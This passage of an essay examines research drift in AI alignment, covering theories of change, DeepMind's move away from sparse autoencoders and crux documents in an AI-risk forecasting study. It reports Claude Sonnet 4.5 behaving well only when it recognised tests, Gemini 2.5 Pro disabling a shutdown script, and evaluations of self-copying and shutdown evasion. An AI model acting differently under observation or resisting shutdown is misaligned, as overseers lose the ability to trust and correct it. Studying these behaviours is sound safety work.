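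Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole chain about a 13 per cent chance of holding. The team has spent months on the top link, but making that link certain would still leave the overall chance at about 13 per cent. Raising the chance that the probe detects unprompted lies from 0.4 to 0.8 would double it to about 26 per cent.

The team therefore marks the link about unprompted lies, on which published results conflict. It decides that a score below 0.7 on 30 transcripts of unprompted lies would break the link, and schedules the next review for four weeks later. If the link broke, the team would stop tuning the probe and either collect better examples or announce that it is building a lie detector. It sets the threshold beforehand because, after six months of work, a team could easily find reasons to call 0.65 encouraging. If the team can't find 30 transcripts of unprompted lies, it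 has at least learned that it has no evidence for its weakest link.

A link in the theory of change that the team treats as established, although nobody has tested it, is a better sign of drift than a weak one. Weak links, like uncertain assumptions, are not signs of drift in themselves. Rating the plan's assumptions could raise the same doubt, but the review also commits the team to a test and a date.

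### Who asks for a theory of change, and when

MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, has made the theory of change part of its first assignment, a research plan. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for that summer's cohort, gives the theory of change 40 of 100 points. Graders check whether the plan explains how the research would reduce a particular risk from AI, which assumptions this depends on and how the project might fail. MATS expects the whole plan to take five to eight hours.

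AI Safety Camp, where teams work together online for three months, lists a theory of change first among its criteria for judging project proposals. For the 2026 round, applicants had three weeks after the first deadline to revise their proposals in response to the organisers' comments, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed theory of change among its criteria for AI governance grants. Its call for technical safety research instead referred applicants to a discussion of *threat models*, which are accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. An applicant could cite a threat model without explaining how the project would prevent the harm it describes.

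All these requirements apply when someone chooses or funds a project, before it has had time to drift. MATS tells its scholars that their work may deviate somewhat from the plan, and that they may need to contact their funder if it changes significantly during the programme's extension. But a scholar who has drifted doesn't know there is anything to report. MATS's research managers, who often hold regular check-ins with scholars, would be well placed to reread the plan with them halfway through.

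### The DeepMind team's change of direction

The most detailed account of an alignment group rethinking its work in this way comes from the Google DeepMind team led by Nanda. The team works on *mechanistic interpretability*, which means studying the inside of a neural network to explain its behaviour. It used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up this aim and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

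The team is most critical of its own research on *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hoped each component would match a concept people could understand. The team spent much of 2024 on the technique and judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations from a given number of components.

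New designs improved this score, but the team could not say what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before autoencoders became useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of 2024.

This was at least close to research drift. The team meant to find out whether autoencoders could make models understandable, but in practice it was working on reducing reconstruction error. An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests how different those problems are. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The team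 carried on with the work, but Nanda remembers wondering at the time whether it was really helping, so someone may have partly noticed that the problem had changed.

The team then asked what it could do with autoencoders that it could not do without them. It looked for a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised with *jailbreaks*, wordings that get round a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a detector built from a few understandable components to ignore misleading cues and so work better on the new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe would.

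The opposite happened. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one autoencoder component could not fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in its data, which was that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for such flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same research, reports that autoencoders at first looked promising but lost their advantage whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

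### Did a review or the results expose the problem?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave autoencoders a lower priority because other groups had also found them disappointing for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. The wider change of direction was also due to the team's doubts that complete reverse-engineering was achievable, and to newer models behaving in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

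The team does not describe a formal theory-of-change review, so there is no basis for crediting one. Disappointing results persuaded the team to act, but it could get those results only after someone had asked what autoencoders were for. The research was going well by the team's original measure, and the team could have kept improving reconstruction for years without a setback. Google DeepMind says the team would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without such practical tasks.

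The team used the question to decide what to measure, and the experiment's results gave it a reason to change course. A review that stops at the question may accomplish much less. The team credits several people, including Rohin Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, with having made many of the same points earlier. It therefore had access to sincere dissent, but it says its own tests are what let it reach a confident conclusion.

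This history comes from the team itself, which may describe its decisions in hindsight as more orderly than they were. But the March report predates the general argument by about nine months and records the negative results in detail, so the team did not invent the disappointment afterwards to support its new approach.

### The team's new rules

The December post turns these lessons into advice for other researchers. A focused project should begin with a theory of change, which the researchers use to choose a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. Because that goal usually concerns future models, they also choose a proxy task they can attempt now. They should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star, and choose another task if not.

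The Google DeepMind team's favourite example is a project at Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's group compared the model's activations on two prompts, one describing a test and the other a real conversation. Subtracting the difference from the model's activations made it less likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The North Star here is to stop models behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this in a current model. The team cautions that the subtraction might have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. It thinks this unlikely but says researchers should check.

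Exploratory projects may start without a proxy task, but they get a time limit, and the team aims for two weeks. The researchers then look for an objective task that could confirm what they think they have found, ideally discussing it with someone outside the project. If they have no such task and want to continue, they should set a new limit and extend only once. If the probe team had checked in every two weeks, it would have had about thirteen chances in six months to compare its work with its original question.

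The remaining rule is to try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied, so the team stopped there. This rule guards against a common tendency among people who build tools to ask what their method can reveal about a behaviour instead of what explains it.

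Even researchers the team admires don't follow all of these rules. Lindsey uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end and is wary of focusing on them earlier. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. Google DeepMind concedes that this project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a proxy task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's group to good judgement and early access to new models, and expects most of its readers to lack those advantages.

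### When the proxy task becomes the substitute problem

A team can adopt all of these rules and still drift towards its proxy task. Google DeepMind acknowledges this. Its example, which closely resembles the probe team's case, is a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and "will ace your benchmark while failing on actual strategic deception".

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that the pursuit of measurable progress will crowd out the pursuit of understanding, although supporters of the new approach hope to pursue both together. Something similar had already happened with autoencoders, where researchers could easily measure reconstruction but not usefulness.

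The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The team also tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about, and to replace it when it does. This is sensible, but it relies on the people who chose the proxy to notice the divergence. The weakest-link step helps somewhat, because it requires them to say in advance what result would show that the proxy had diverged.

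Current models may also be a poor guide to future ones. One commenter on the December post discussed a technique in which researchers start a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This draws secrets out of current models, perhaps because they aren't on guard against it. More capable models might be, so a team that ranked methods by their present performance could choose the wrong one. The commenter suggested making a model aware of the technique and testing it again. In reply, a defender of the post agreed that artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction but preferred real ones wherever they offer a good proxy. The probe team needs some version of the commenter's test, because a model that is good at deceiving its overseers may not resemble one that lies on request.

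When no adequate proxy exists yet, Google DeepMind thinks researchers should usually wait until models improve. It says it would be reasonable, for example, not to study lie detection until someone has found better natural examples of deception. In a companion post, it still wants better ways to monitor models for deception, but warns that naive approaches have significant conceptual problems. A thorough review could therefore lead the probe team to suspend its project, though a team six months in would be very reluctant to do so.

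### Discoveries without a theory of change

Some researchers think requiring a theory of change does harm even when a team applies it well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on the December post that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had developed their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

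*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case using Galileo's telescope. The telescope had obvious practical uses, and the Venetian senate doubled Galileo's salary after seeing distant ships through it. Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical purpose and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a comparable chance to learn what thinking is.

A reader objected that Galileo had not acted on a whim, because he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo had an intended problem but no theory of change, and a researcher needs only an intended problem to notice drift. Curiosity-driven projects could therefore skip the theory of change and just write down their question and the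 date.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and says that its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the field would benefit from shifting towards practical problems. It also says that recognising a great idea is harder than persevering with one. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence on this point, because people remember them for having succeeded and nobody has counted the equally curious researchers who spent decades on questions that led nowhere.

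Ngo's objection applies most strongly to the two-week limit, since a deep idea could easily look hopeless after two weeks. The team answers that researchers can treat the limit as a date to check in and decide whether to continue. Used this way, the limit barely restricts a curious researcher and is still enough to serve as a check on drift.

### A chain written to justify the project

A theory of change may have little effect if the researcher has already chosen the project. MATS asks scholars to justify their choice of project in an assignment modelled on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in AI safety. It wants them to learn to explain the importance of their research "persuasively and tactfully". This is a useful skill, but practising it gives scholars little reason to conclude that their project is a mistake.

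The exercise could even make drift harder to notice, because explaining a possibility can make it seem more likely, as in the experiments Hirt and Markman describe. A scholar who spends hours explaining how a probe for false statements will prevent a catastrophe may become more confident in the weakest step in the argument without having tested it.

MATS's marking scheme rewards applicants for stating their plan's key assumptions, uncertainties and possible failures. AI Safety Camp brings in outsiders before it decides on a project, while the applicant can still change it. Both measures make the theory of change more than an advertisement, but applicants who want a place or a grant will probably still choose weaknesses that sound manageable.

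Google DeepMind instead lets researchers choose a proxy task after exploring, to fit what they have found, because the task can still prove them wrong. For example, researchers it supervised noticed components in a model that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. They predicted that changing these components would make the model give made-up answers about unfamiliar people or things, and it did. A theory of change written at the same stage cannot be proved wrong in this way, which is the reason to tie its weakest step to an observation that could disprove it.

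### Reviews of whole agendas

Researchers in other groups may be working on the same substitute problem as the team, so some critics have reviewed large parts of the field at once. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. Soares expects that an AI system's capabilities will at some point generalise much further than its alignment, causing safety properties that held in weaker systems to fail. He reviewed a series of research plans, including work on truthful AI and on getting models to reveal what they know, and argued that most did not address this problem. He also warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans.

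Soares was in effect adding the same link to everyone's chain. The probe team's chain needs it too, because none of its five links is the claim that the probe will keep working in much more capable models. An outsider can help just by pointing out that a link is missing, even if the link turns out to be stronger than the outsider thinks. Soares believes this one is weak, but in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputed the analogy with human evolution that is often used to support that view. Pope argued that human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they had learned, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck waiting to be removed.

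John Wentworth, whose research was among the work Soares discussed, published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What to Do About It* in December 2024. He compared the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, most researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival plausibly depends on them. Newcomers, he suggested, try the hard problems, make no headway and move to work that produces results and attracts funding. He was describing research drift across a whole field. However, he took the diagnosis as his starting point and did not defend it area by area. Because his criticism applies to nearly everyone, a particular team can learn little from it about whether it has drifted.

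The argument resumed under DeepMind's post a year later, and this time one of the people criticised replied. Ngo complained that whole areas of the field were not trying to solve misalignment. He also predicted a kind of drift in which a project to stop models behaving differently under test turns into one that gathers evidence to convince politicians and AI company leaders. Shah replied that several current lines of work, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe. He added that most progress in the world comes from this kind of incremental work.

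Ngo then narrowed his claim. He apologised for some of his wording, separated engineering work on alignment from work whose main effect is political, and said he wanted more science that might explain intelligence itself. The two still disagreed about whether engineering without that understanding can reliably reduce the risk. If Shah is right, a team that monitors models' reasoning is working on the intended problem, but to Ngo it may seem to have given up on that problem. A reviewer with a different theory of change can thus report drift when the team has only made a different judgement about what will work. The reviewer can avoid such false alarms by comparing the work with the team's own stated outcome before questioning that outcome.

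### Do reviews change what people work on?

The DeepMind team did change its work, but it is one team, and the change followed experiments as well as reflection. Its members also reported that reading through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training was much less productive until they had a North Star in mind.

Another critic, who had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems as early as 2021, commented that the team's disappointment with its earlier approach had been entirely foreseeable. The critic may well have been right, but the field kept investing in autoencoders for years after that list, which suggests that outside criticism alone has limited effect.

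In the winter of 2023–24, scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rated their ability to construct a theory of change 1.25 points higher out of 10 than before, compared with 1.93 points for their breadth of knowledge. Alumni graded the scholars' research plans and gave a median score of 76 out of 100. These figures don't show how many scholars changed or dropped a project because of what they wrote, and a scholar who had only become better at defending a project could report the same improvement.

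*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability. It does not report how many of them moved from other projects or why they moved.

MATS could easily find out more, because its scholars have typically written a plan near the start of the programme and presented a poster at the end. Someone who had not supervised the projects could compare the two and count how many scholars had changed their question without saying so, as researchers have done with clinical trial protocols and the published papers. If MATS also had a random half of the scholars reread their theory of change in the sixth week, comparing the two halves would show whether the review made any difference.

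## Crux documents in AI alignment

A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change one's conclusion. A *crux document* lists the cruxes on which a research plan or a disagreement depends. It can cover more than a theory of change does, because a plan may also depend on beliefs outside the chain from result to outcome, such as the belief that no other group will do the work sooner.

### Double crux

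The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation method called *double crux*, in which two people who disagree look for one belief that would change both their minds.

CFAR's example is about school uniforms. One person favours them because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and would stop favouring them if this were false. The other thinks it is false, but would accept uniforms if it were true. The two now agree on what evidence would matter, which CFAR counts as progress even before anyone looks at the evidence.

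To find such a belief, the two people first define their terms and choose a specific case. They list their cruxes separately, so that neither anchors on the other's, and then compare lists. When they find a shared crux, each imagines learning the answer and checks whether it would change their mind. If the crux is too vague to investigate, they look for another crux that it depends on.

Suppose the leader of the deception team tries this with a critic. The leader lists the claim that the probe will still work on larger models, but the critic would object to the project either way. The critic lists the claim that a model told to say something false isn't deceiving anyone. If the leader admits that this would be a reason to stop, they have found a double crux.

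Many disagreements don't depend on a single belief, because people often hold a view for several reasons, none of them decisive, and two people may have entirely different cruxes. CFAR allows for this, suggesting that someone with eight partial reasons, any five of which would be enough, should just say so and carry on. It also called its advice on finding cruxes the weakest part of its teaching. In the CFAR handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien labels the material "preliminary/tentative".

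### Writing the cruxes down

CFAR recommends using paper or a whiteboard so that everyone is discussing the same statement. A crux document also includes a probability for each belief and an explanation of how the conclusion would change if the belief turned out to be true or false.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains data from a study of disagreement about AI risk. Each row gives a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, their probability that some earlier event will happen, and their probability of catastrophe if it does. One participant, under the alias Eve, put the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent. She gave severe cyberattacks that rely on AI a 15 per cent chance of happening, but her estimate of the risk would still be 3 per cent if they did, so the question was not a crux for her.

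Nobody has to estimate the probability of the conclusion if the crux is false, because it follows from the other numbers. Write *u* for the present probability of the conclusion, *c* for the probability of the crux, and *a* for the probability of the conclusion if the crux is true:

probability of the conclusion if the crux is false = (*u* − *ca*) / (1 − *c*)

A negative answer, or one above 1, means the estimates contradict each other. This check is useful because people can easily write down inconsistent probabilities.

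### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such cruxes could narrow a real disagreement. In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters* (generalists with a strong forecasting record) and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field.

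Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which had to resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on.

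Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. *Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. *Value of discrimination* is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, and is negative if the gap is expected to widen. Both scores weight each possible answer by its probability, so a dramatic but very unlikely event usually scores low.

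The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. These are the forecasts of the pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, that the researchers used to illustrate its score:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
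| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22.2 per cent, so the expected gap once the answer is known is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The answer should therefore narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

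The official score uses a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can matter more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. It measures the disagreement between probabilities *p* and *q* as (*p* − *q*) multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their odds. Blake and Yael's disagreement is expected to fall from 0.493 to 0.466, or by 5.35 per cent.

The gap between Yael and Blake would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing, because Yael would then worry less while Blake's view would hardly change. Some questions would drive people further apart. One was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Nanda, Ngo, Shah and Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. A yes would reduce the median concerned participant's estimate to 6 per cent but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Resolving the question was expected to increase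 disagreement between the median pair by about 10 per cent.

Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. People often argue about both, so by writing down their probabilities, these participants at least learned which arguments they could skip.

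Views moved little over the eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why views moved so little.

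With only 22 participants, chance could explain much of the ranking of questions. A score of 5 per cent is also hard to judge without similar studies for comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one question that would settle the matter, because if they did, they would probably already disagree less.

Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. The closest thing to a follow-up covers the Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament, from which the institute had recruited the sceptics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts were about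 equally accurate overall on those questions. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason so far to trust one group's view of the long-term risk over the other's.

### The crux a drifted team leaves out

All of this concerned a disagreement both sides knew about. Research drift is harder to catch, because a crux document can expose it only if the team lists its belief that the substitute problem is relevant to the intended one. People tend to list cruxes they already doubt, and a team that has drifted doesn't doubt this belief.

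Scoring the cruxes can make matters worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader of the probe team puts the chance that the project is worth another six months at 60 per cent, and someone persuades the leader to list every belief behind that estimate. The last column gives the average size of the change in the estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. This measure is a simpler version of value of information.

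| Belief | Chance it is true | Worth continuing if true | Worth continuing if false | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe will work on larger models. | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Developers will let us read their models' activations. | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A model told to say something false is deceiving. | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reviewers will ask for another dataset. | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

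The belief about instructed falsehoods would do the most damage if it were false, but it ranks third because the leader is almost certain of it. A busy team would investigate larger models first and might never get to it. A team that has drifted further will be more certain of this belief and so will rank it lower.

Ranking the beliefs by how much damage they would do if false puts the right one first. Rosenberg and colleagues made a similar list of "red flags", events that a group thought unlikely but that would greatly increase its concern. If an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the sceptic gave that finding only a 1 per cent chance.

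This ranking could make the list too long, because every project depends on many beliefs that would be disastrous if false, such as the belief that the team's code measures what it appears to measure. To keep the list short, the team could make only one entry compulsory, even if members feel certain of it: "Our result would help to answer the original question because…" The probe team would have to complete that sentence using its dated question from the first week.

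The study of AI risk suggests another gap. Its questions had to be about observable events, mostly by 2030, but much of the disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants doubted that past rates of change were a good guide to AI. Similarly, the probe team may list only beliefs that an experiment could settle. Whether an instructed falsehood counts as deception is partly a question of definition, so even if someone thought of it, the team could leave it out as untestable.

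### Are the stated cruxes the real ones?

People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants in the study often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI, one from 60 to 30 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues consider these changes hard to reconcile with the participants' expectations, although a broad shift in politics is not the same as one policy.

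Stated cruxes can also change when people think for longer. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37 per cent if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17 per cent, so an event that had seemed to increase the risk now seemed to reduce it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. A team that fills in its crux document in ten minutes should probably not rely on the numbers.

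Another approach is to infer people's cruxes from what they say elsewhere. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this for arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where the two sides disagree. An outsider could do the same with the probe team's proposal, talks and draft paper. Checking the definitional premises would be especially useful, because the outsider might notice that "deception" means misleading an overseer in the proposal but obeying an instruction to say something false in the draft. This would work even if the team didn't doubt the belief.

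### When a crux resolves and the plan stays the same

Suppose the probe team did list the right crux, with the threshold of 0.7 from its theory-of-change review. The probe then scores 0.55 on unprompted lies, and the team keeps tuning it.

This could be reasonable. The transcripts may have been faulty, or the team may have since learned something else that supports the project. The wording of the crux may also have been too loose. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned person may imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that technically counts. They could appear to disagree about what a "yes" would mean when they are picturing different events.

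But perhaps the belief was never a crux, and the team listed it because it sounded like a good reason. Or it was a crux, and the team is unwilling to give up six months of work. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and the team may not know either. Isch and colleagues report that researchers who kept their views after an adversarial collaboration sometimes cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis. People would say this whether they were right to stand firm or merely stubborn.

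A written crux at least makes the inconsistency visible. The team could agree beforehand that if a crux resolves against the plan, it will either change the plan or add a dated explanation of why the belief turned out not to matter. One such explanation may be sound, but after three, a new colleague reading the document could fairly ask whether any result would make the team stop.

Participants in the 2023 study were forecasting a risk and had no project to abandon, so the study doesn't show how often research groups would act on their cruxes. An alignment group that keeps its old crux documents could check its own record by counting how many cruxes have resolved against its plans and how many of those plans it then changed.
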